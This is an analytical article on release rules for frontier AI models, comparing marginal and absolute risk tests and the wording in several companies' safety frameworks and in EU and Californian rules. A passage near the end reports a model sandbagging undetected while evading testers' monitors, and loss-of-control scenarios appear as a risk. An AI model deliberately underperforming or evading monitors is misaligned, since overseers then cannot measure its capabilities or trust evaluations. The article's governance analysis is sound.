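# Defining "substantially worse than the alternatives" in release rules for frontier AI models

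## The two-part release test and its terms

A release rule for a frontier AI model (one at or near the most capable of its day) sets out when the developer may make the model available, and how openly. The rule applies once the model is finished, when the developer can keep it for internal use, open it to vetted partners, sell access through a hosted service, or publish the weights, the learned parameters with which anyone can run and modify the model. Some release rules combine two tests. The first is a fixed limit on dangerous capability, set in advance, that does not depend on what other developers do. The second is a relative test, which a model passes if releasing it would not make outcomes substantially worse than a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools, information and AI models against which the developer compares the new model.

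How openly a developer releases a model matters because publishing weights is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back, see how people use it, or stop them from training away its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that no one can make sure every existing copy gets a safety update. A developer that sells access keeps control of its safeguards (the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and access limits that reduce harm from a capable model) and can tighten them after release. The test therefore applies to a model in a particular form of release with particular safeguards, and the same weights may pass as a hosted service but fail as a download.

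### Absolute and marginal risk

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behavior over a specified time horizon. This is the sum, over every possible outcome, of the outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Absolute risk is that sum, and marginal risk is the difference between the sum with the new model and the sum under the baseline.

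Suppose that, with existing tools, a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening in the coming year and would kill 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 100. If releasing a model raises the chance to 1.2%, the absolute risk becomes 120 expected deaths and the marginal risk is 20. The marginal risk could also be stated as a 20% increase, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, advise against this because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage margin would allow the largest increases in deaths from the hazards that already kill the most people.

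Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that catastrophes are too rare and context-dependent for anyone to have good evidence of their absolute probability, whereas a comparison can still be meaningful when both totals are uncertain. The comparison depends on the baseline, which could be, for example, human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify even whether their baseline includes modern AI systems. A frozen baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, is fixed at a stated date. A moving baseline includes whatever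 is available on the day of the decision. This allows baseline drift, in which accepted risk grows as each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The idea is older than frontier AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Marginal risk entered AI policy mainly through the argument over open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes an earlier policy brief by Bommasani and others, which recommended judging open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors turned that advice into a procedure. They published it a week after the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public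 more than 50 questions about open models, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

In the procedure's six steps, the assessor names the threat, establishes the existing risk, establishes the existing defenses, presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and judged six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers had long had such tools. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could tune open image models to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the tuned models.

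The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in favor of judging greater openness by marginal risk, but this agreement has not yet led to measurements of that risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

### The test in symbols

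Let m be the model in the form in which the developer proposes to release it, B the baseline, and C a measure of dangerous capability. H(B) is the expected harm over a stated period if people have only the baseline. H(B with m) is the expected harm over the same period if they have the new model as well. A model passes both parts of the test if:

C(m) ≤ L

H(B with m) − H(B) ≤ d

L is the fixed limit. The left side of the lower line is the marginal risk, and d is the margin, the largest increase over the baseline that does not count as substantial. The marginal risk can be negative, for instance when a model helps people who patch software more than people who attack it.

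The lower line compares two states of the world, which is easy to confuse with comparing two models. Williams and colleagues give an example where this matters. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, in which an AI system escapes human direction, a second such model could double that chance. Someone who compared the two models would find no difference and might put the second's marginal risk at zero. Under the formula, it is almost one percentage point, about as much as the first model added.

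Loss of control poses another difficulty for the relative test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which first estimates the risk without AI and then what AI adds, notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. If the baseline is a world without AI, H(B) is zero for these harms, so marginal risk equals absolute risk and the relative test becomes an ordinary limit on risk.

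The length of the period also affects the result of the test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years and would then fall outside the test. Open weights make this problem worse because copies of the model outlast any period the rule-writer picks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related point that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model could do after others have fine-tuned it.

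Neither line has a term for benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors said their own procedure is not a complete framework for release decisions, because it cannot weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk and does not count what is lost by withholding a model. It also does not cover risks that nobody has thought of. The two-part test has the same gaps. A rule-writer can account for benefits only when choosing L and d, by setting either number higher if the expected benefits are large.

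### Capability as a stand-in for harm

Developers rarely estimate H. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers mostly express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a proxy for the harm it might cause. Replacing harm with capability in the relative test gives C(m) − C(B) ≤ d, where C(B) is the score that people reach with the best alternative and d is the margin, now measured in points on the capability measure.

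Suppose C is the percentage of steps in a hazardous-task test that a novice completes with the model. Novices complete 30% of the steps with the best available alternative and 33% with a new model. Uplift is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with the baseline tools. With the best alternative as the baseline, the new model's uplift is 3 percentage points. If the fixed limit is 40% and the margin is 5 points, the model passes both tests.

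Scores are attractive because a developer can measure them before release. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), getting from a score to expected harm also requires a causal scenario that leads from the hazard to the damage, and an estimate of likelihood and severity for each pathway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, with one set of estimates for attackers who get no significant benefit from AI and another for attackers who use it fully. Few harms have enough data for this kind of modeling. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for frontier AI still highly unreliable, and for now they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the thresholds.

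So the shortcut is defensible, but it assumes, among other things, that equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in harm. Suppose a hazardous task has ten steps, a novice must get all ten right to cause any harm, and success on each step is independent of the others. Raising the success rate per step from 30% to 35% increases the chance of finishing by about 0.002 percentage points. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the chance from about 35% to about 60%. Both increases in the success rate per step exactly equal the 5-point margin. Real tasks are more complicated, partly because people retry failed steps, but there is no reason to expect a margin in points to represent the same difference in harm everywhere on the scale.

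The shortcut also assumes that nothing else about the harm changes with the release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note that risk also depends on factors such as the number of malicious users, how capable and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. The test may also not measure what makes an attack difficult. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors suggest that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks, in which case a model could score well on a test of knowledge but add little to the danger.

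Another assumption is that bad actors could and would use the best alternative. Williams, Dreksler and their co-authors doubt that this holds for misuse. A would-be attacker may not know that the riskier alternative exists. Switching may be a nuisance, particularly from a hosted service to an open model that the attacker has to run. Or the attacker may do better with two models of different strengths than with either alone. In each case, a new model that only equals the best alternative still raises expected harm. For accidents, the best alternative is hardly relevant. If a model gives bad health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who follow it, whatever rival models do.

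Comparing scores overstates the marginal risk when something other than the measured capability limits harm, and understates it when the new model reaches more people or is used together with an older one. A developer that reports a 3-point difference has evidence about C but still needs an argument that connects that difference to H.

### Why the rule has two halves

Under a fixed limit alone, a developer may have to hold back a model that adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that an open model's added risk is minimal if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The simplest case is a chatbot that recites what Wikipedia has on a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that static standards could also handicap a developer if other actors proceed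 with less stringent safeguards. Readers should probably discount this warning a little because the Forum is an industry body, but a limit that binds only careful developers does leave the models of careless ones in circulation.

A relative test alone sets no upper limit on risk. Once one developer has released a model with a given level of risk, each later developer may release one that is slightly riskier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. Other industries are not regulated this way. Williams, Dreksler and their co-authors find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

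A relative test becomes easier to pass as the world becomes more dangerous. If the baseline already carries a probability q of some catastrophe over the period, and the new model would independently cause it with probability p, the model's marginal risk is p(1 − q). When q is small, this is nearly all of p, which is why the second 1% model above added almost a full percentage point. As q approaches 1, the marginal risk of the same model shrinks toward zero.

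The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues along these lines that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Its example is three developers who each run an independent risk of 80%. If the risk is of the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2%, and without any one of them it would still be 96%. Each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, so all three would pass a test with a 5-point margin. These numbers are extreme, and the effect is negligible when every probability is small. But a release rule has to hold up in the bad cases, where the relative test gives the least protection because it loosens as q rises, unlike a fixed limit.

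### The joint reading and the waiver reading

A rule that mentions both tests must also specify how they combine. On the joint reading, a model must pass both. On the waiver reading, passing the relative test exempts a model from the fixed limit, or from the safeguards that the limit would otherwise require. A single word in the rule can determine which reading applies, with "and" giving the joint reading and "or" or "unless" giving the waiver reading.

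The hazardous-task test, with its limit of 40 and margin of 5 points, can be applied again to four candidate models. For the first three, the best alternative scores 30. Before the fourth is ready, another developer releases a model that scores 41.

| Candidate | Score | Best alternative | Uplift | At or under the limit of 40? | Within the margin of 5? | Joint reading | Waiver reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
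| First | 33 | 30 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Release | Release |
| Second | 38 | 30 | 8 | Yes | No | Hold | Release |
| Third | 43 | 30 | 13 | No | No | Hold | Hold |
| Fourth | 43 | 41 | 2 | No | Yes | Hold | Release |

Only the first model qualifies for release under the joint reading, while all but the third qualify under the waiver reading. The third and fourth models have the same score, so a novice gets equally far with either, and the fourth qualifies under the waiver reading only because of what someone else released in the meantime. The second model adds 8 points to what a novice can do, which is more than the margin allows, but it qualifies under the waiver reading because that reading doesn't apply the relative test to models below the limit.

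The argument for a waiver is that if an equally capable model is already out with weak safeguards, stricter safeguards on one's own model may do little for the world as a whole, and they take time and money. Williams, Dreksler and their co-authors, who found versions of this reasoning in several companies' policies, grant that it is intuitively reasonable. But they say that before relying on it, a developer would have to establish that the other model has crossed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk.

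All of this is hard to establish. Developers struggle to judge whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A developer knows much less about a rival's model, and competitive pressure biases its guesses toward the answer that permits release.

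Even a correct answer may not excuse the developer. The same policy brief gives the analogy of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, and the waiver reading accepts that defense. Some courts would instead hold all five owners liable, although no single owner's precautions could have prevented the illness.

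The joint reading also has a real drawback. The developer of the fourth model must hold it back even though it adds 2 points to what anyone can already get, and would have to hold back even a model that added nothing, because the best alternative is itself over the limit. The developer can still add safeguards until the score falls to 40 or below, or choose a form of release in which safeguards hold. The rule's owner can also raise the limit, but then someone has to decide openly that 43 is acceptable. Under the waiver reading, the developer that released the model scoring 41 has in effect made that decision for everyone.

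## How existing policies and laws word the comparison

Developers of frontier models set out their release rules mainly in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. The clauses they collected use "small", "meaningfully", "uniquely" or "material" rather than the phrase "substantially worse than the alternatives", and none quantifies the word it uses.

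Companies revise these frameworks often, so any quoted clause needs a date. Anthropic's current wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. The other four companies' wording is as of October 2025, and anyone relying on it in a new rule should first check for a later version.

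### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy took competitors into account only in an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example, which Williams and colleagues quote, was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless it was stopped. If AI would help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with government authorities.

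Anthropic justified this exception as self-defense, without claiming that a less restricted model of its own would add little risk. A competitor that was merely careless would not have triggered the exception.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, went much further. It covered any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that its own addition to the risk would then be "small", so it might lower the safeguards it otherwise required of itself. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and make the case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still included the clause.

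The word "small" constrains Anthropic less in this clause than it seems to. Anthropic inferred that the increase in risk would be small from another developer's bad behavior, and did not promise to check this before lowering its safeguards. The inference is especially weak when the other developer is only about to pass the threshold, because the baseline then includes a model that nobody can use yet.

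In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The introduction describes the previous policy as a promise to bring absolute risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers would do the same. That isn't quite accurate, since versions 2.0 to 2.2 contained the clause on a "small" increase.

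The comparison with competitors now belongs to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Extra duties apply if Anthropic determines that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high absolute level of risk industry-wide, and if it justifies going ahead "based partly on" a marginal risk analysis. It must then:

- set out what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
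- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- describe any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If the analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

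The clause does not limit how large the increase may be. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its systems are "relatively lower" in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A competitor's published open-weight model fits that description, but the policy leaves open whether a hosted model does. Arguably it does not, because its developer could still restrict it. The policy also does not specify when a partial role becomes a major one, although that distinction determines who has to approve the report.

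The result is closest to the waiver reading, because the clause applies when absolute risk is high and lets a relative argument help justify going ahead anyway. Since 2024, Anthropic has added procedure and become firmer in one respect. For chemical and biological weapons that are already known, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of competitors, whereas the 2024 clause would have let it lower them. For more dangerous future capabilities, it no longer has a list of required safeguards that a comparison could waive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and thinks the change broke promises many people had relied on.

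An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes when competitors' progress or safety measures would lead the company to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall level of risk reduction.

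Neither commitment covers a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the most important case for a relative test. The commitments also do not apply when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

The policy's changelog records no change to the marginal-risk clause in versions 3.1 to 3.4. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it, and version 3.2 let the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports. As for how much Anthropic relies on the clause in practice, its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight headline claims about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and none is a comparison with competitors. One, for example, is that the expected harm from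 known misalignment is low. The appendix may soon matter more. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it may soon cross its threshold for AI-driven acceleration and is considering another update to the policy.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no clause on competitors. The company added one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of April 2025. The clause concerns another developer's system that has High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, but lacks comparable safeguards. Williams and colleagues reproduce its conditions. OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area of capability only if it:

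1. rigorously confirms that another developer has developed or released such a system;
2. assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
3. publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's clause is also a waiver, but it is better drafted than Anthropic's 2024 waiver. OpenAI has to assess the size of the increase, which Anthropic presumed. The clause also places the burden of proof correctly, because OpenAI's safeguards stay unchanged if it cannot confirm what a competitor has done. Under Anthropic's current appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay if that evidence is lacking.

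The condition on overall risk still has a gap because OpenAI's clause compares relaxing its safeguards to keeping them, whereas the relative test defined earlier compares the world with the new model to the world without it. Suppose that releasing a model with full safeguards adds 4 expected deaths a year, and relaxing the safeguards adds another 4. With a margin of 5, the relaxation passes, even though releasing the model with relaxed safeguards adds 8. A rule-writer who borrows this clause should apply the margin to the whole release.

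The terms "developed" and "more protective" also need tightening. Because the other system only has to be "developed", a model that a competitor uses only internally could count, even though outside attackers have no access to it and the baseline for misuse has not changed. "More protective" sets no minimum margin, so if the competitor has published open weights with no working safeguards, almost any safeguard satisfies the condition.

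It is not known whether the rewrite will keep, change or drop the clause. OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, explaining that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mostly about new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing power and has become mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI does not appear to have published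 a replacement text by December 2026, so the April 2025 clause is the last known wording.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. Its rule on accepting risk has no exception based on what competitors do. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. Both frameworks apply, so safeguards that OpenAI relaxed under the 2025 clause in the first would still have to keep risk at an acceptable level under the second.

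The definitions of its risk tiers also contain comparisons. A model in the lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor uplift to experts. A model reaches the next tier if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison works as a fixed limit that competitors' releases cannot raise. If C(B) is the score that novices reached with 2021 tools, then C(m) − C(B) ≤ d means the same as C(m) ≤ C(B) + d, and the right-hand side is constant.

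Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers models that a well-resourced team could use to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Both companies thus use fixed baselines to judge whether a capability is dangerous, but baselines that change over time when deciding how to respond.

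### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to Anthropic, at least for a while. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, did not mention risk relative to competitors. The second, from February 2025, stated that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues note that this line is absent from the September 2025 version, which keeps a narrower provision on securing model weights against theft.

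Under that provision, Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of other publicly available models with weaker security. On an ordinary reading, "publicly available" covers both open-weight and hosted models. The reasoning is sound when the other model is open-weight, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a similar one. It is much weaker when the other model is hosted, because the developer of a hosted model can still block dangerous requests, whereas a thief who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

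"Meaningfully different" also describes capabilities, not risk. If two models score equally well on a test but one costs far less to run, stealing the cheaper one could still increase harm. The provision works as a waiver for security measures. For other measures, the framework states only that some lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That statement is not yet an exception, though a company could later use it to justify one.

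### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison part of the threshold. It helps determine whether a model has reached the threshold, not whether a competitor's model excuses a dangerous capability that has already been found. If the baseline includes existing tools, the rule has only a relative test, with no separate fixed limit to enforce or waive.

Meta's wording is the strictest about causation, so it is the most permissive about release. Its February 2025 framework defines thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario Meta has identified. A model meets the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues find it unclear exactly how Meta applies this.

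The definition fails when either of two models would be enough to enable an attack. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in the coming year if attackers have neither model X nor model Y, and a 1% chance if they have either or both. Without X, attackers would use Y, so the chance would still be 1% and X is not uniquely enabling. The same is true of Y. Neither model meets the critical threshold, although together they have made the attack ten times as likely.

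The order of release also matters. X is critical if Meta finishes it before Y exists, but it passes if Meta waits until a competitor has released Y. If two developers each expect the other to release, each can clear its own model by pointing to the other's, and both models are released even though neither would have passed alone. Asking whether the scenario would occur without any model of this capability would avoid the problem, because X and Y would then both fail.

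The word "uniquely" creates a second difficulty, even with a single model. Suppose a group attempting an attack has a 10% chance of success with existing tools and a 60% chance with the new model. Most people would call that a substantial difference, but the attack might have succeeded anyway, so it is hard to claim that it could not have happened without the model. Read literally, the definition covers only models that are necessary for the harm and misses those that make it much more likely. Meta also weighs potential benefits when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold.

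Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, defines the baseline more clearly than the effect of the comparison. When Microsoft decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, it considers the uplift the model may provide over "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. This baseline changes over time and explicitly includes competitors' models. However, the framework doesn't qualify the uplift with a word such as "substantially". Microsoft commits to considering the uplift along with other factors, such as safeguards and how well institutions can respond, but does not state how much uplift would raise the model's level or how little would lower it.

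Amazon's thresholds for weapons and for offensive cyber operations require "material" uplift beyond other publicly available research or existing tools, "such as internet search". It is unclear whether existing tools include other AI models. An open-weight model is an existing tool in the ordinary sense, but Amazon's only example predates modern AI, and Williams and colleagues say only that the comparison might include other models. The threshold stays fairly stable if the comparison is with search, but if it includes the best model anyone can download, the threshold changes whenever a better one is released.

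### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code separates security measures, which protect a model from theft and unauthorized access, from safety measures, which govern how the model behaves and who can use it. Williams and colleagues conclude that Commitment 6 of the Code appears to permit comparison with open models for security measures, but that the Code's position on safety measures is less clear.

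The security exemption covers only a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters the public can download. "Inferior" avoids the usual argument about how much is too much, since a model that equals or slightly exceeds the best open-weight model doesn't qualify. The condition is harder to apply when a model is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field. The sensible reading is that the model must be inferior in each capability relevant to the risk, and a rule-writer who copies the exemption should state this in the text.

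Allowing this only for security makes sense because a stolen copy of a model adds little if thieves could have downloaded a better one. But weaker safety measures affect everyone who uses the model, including people who would never have looked for an open-weight alternative.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a different kind of comparison. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risk from information a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model.

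The last part of the exclusion matters most for a relative test. A developer can point to a textbook or a website but not to another developer's chatbot, so it cannot directly use a competitor's release to justify its own. It could still do so indirectly, because if someone publishes a model's output on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model. A drafter could prevent this by excluding AI-generated material, although proving where a text came from would be difficult.

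The exclusion also covers only information, so a developer cannot rely on the existence of a manual if its model troubleshoots a failed experiment over several weeks or carries out a cyberattack itself. The statute does not define "substantially similar form", and the phrase is harder to apply to material that is public but scattered. If a model gathers steps from forty obscure papers into one protocol, there is a good argument that the protocol's form is substantially different, because only the individual facts were already accessible.

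SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report on their models and on serious incidents, but it is not a release rule. The exclusion narrows the risks the law covers without setting a capability limit or a margin. In its own policy, Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and it addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

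### The wording compared

No company clause that allows a comparison with competitors follows the joint reading. In the table, "relative only" means that the comparison defines the threshold and there is no separate fixed limit.

| Rule | Baseline | Qualifying word | How it combines with a fixed limit | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems | "Relatively lower" | Waiver in effect, with disclosure and sometimes board approval | Size of the increase; which risks are unavoidable |
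| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A competitor's system without comparable safeguards | "Meaningfully" | Waiver of safeguards, with conditions | Size of the increase; how much more protective |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, second weapons tier | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" | Works as a fixed limit | Size of the uplift |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | "Meaningfully different" | Waiver, for security | Whether hosted models count |
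| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | "Uniquely" | Relative only | Cases with several sufficient models |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools, including open-weight models | None | Relative, as one factor among several | What the comparison changes |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | "Material" | Relative only, if AI models count as tools | Whether AI models count |
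| EU Code, security measures | Any more capable open-weight model | "Inferior" | Waiver | Models stronger in only one field |
| California's SB 53 | Public sources other than foundation models | "Substantially similar" | Neither; it narrows the risks covered | How similar the form must be |

The qualifying words have no numbers attached, but they aren't interchangeable because they apply to different things. OpenAI's "meaningfully" describes an increase in risk across society, Google DeepMind's qualifier describes a difference between two models' capabilities, and Amazon's "material" describes the help a user receives. A model could add a material amount of help for each user without meaningfully increasing overall risk if almost nobody wanted to use it for harm.

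The policies also differ in where they place the burden of proof. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires the company to find that an increase is *not* meaningful before it relaxes any safeguards, so they stay in place if the evidence is inconclusive. Amazon's threshold applies only once someone finds that uplift *is* material, so the same inconclusive evidence would not prevent release. This difference could easily matter more than the choice between "meaningful" and "material", which most readers would struggle to rank. A rule that uses "substantially worse" is ambiguous in the same way unless it states who has to show what.

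Applying the clauses to one model shows how they differ. Suppose that, on the hazardous-task test used earlier, novices complete 20% of the steps with internet search and the other tools of 2021, 41% with an open-weight model that has no effective safeguards, and 43% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 23 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 2 percentage points over the open-weight model.

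Meta's definition would probably not class the new model as critical, because attackers could use the open-weight one. Microsoft would count 2 points of uplift, and Google DeepMind could lower its security level if it judged that 2 points was not a meaningful difference. OpenAI's 2025 clause would let the company relax its safeguards if the open-weight model had High or Critical capability and the clause's other conditions were met. Anthropic could go ahead because of the comparison if it explained its reasoning in a Risk Report. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, Anthropic would also need approval from its board and the Trust.

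OpenAI's other framework gives the opposite result, since a 23-point gain over the tools of 2021 could well be "meaningful" assistance. The EU Code's security exemption would not apply because the new model's 43 is not inferior to the open-weight model's 41. Under SB 53, the developer could not cite the open-weight model and would have to show that the information was available elsewhere in a similar form. Under Amazon's framework, the uplift is 23 points if "existing tools" includes nothing beyond internet search and 2 points if it includes open-weight models. Amazon's wording allows either reading.

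## Setting the fixed capability limit

The fixed limit matters most when every rival's model already exceeds it, because the relative test then blocks very few releases. The limit therefore has to stay the same whatever other developers have released. A drafter can check this by imagining that a competitor publishes the weights of a far more dangerous model. If that would change whether the developer's own model is within the limit, the limit isn't fixed.

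OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could fail this check even without its waiver clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are sufficient. The evidence OpenAI lists for the committee to consider includes the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A careless release by another company could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient, even if no one invokes the waiver.

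### Capability, risk and residual risk

A capability limit is something the model must not be able to do, such as guiding a novice through a particular hazardous task. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is one example. A model reaches it if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

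To apply such a limit, the developer needs test results from a version of the model that rarely refuses, running with the best available tools. Evaluators could still disagree about what words like "many" and "well-defended" mean. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion.

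The easiest way to evade a capability limit is to test badly. A developer that gives the model few attempts or poor tools will get a low score, and OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that several companies' frameworks nevertheless treat measured performance as the model's full ability. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

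A risk limit instead sets a maximum probability for harm of a given severity. Other industries use such limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but sets no maximum probability for it.

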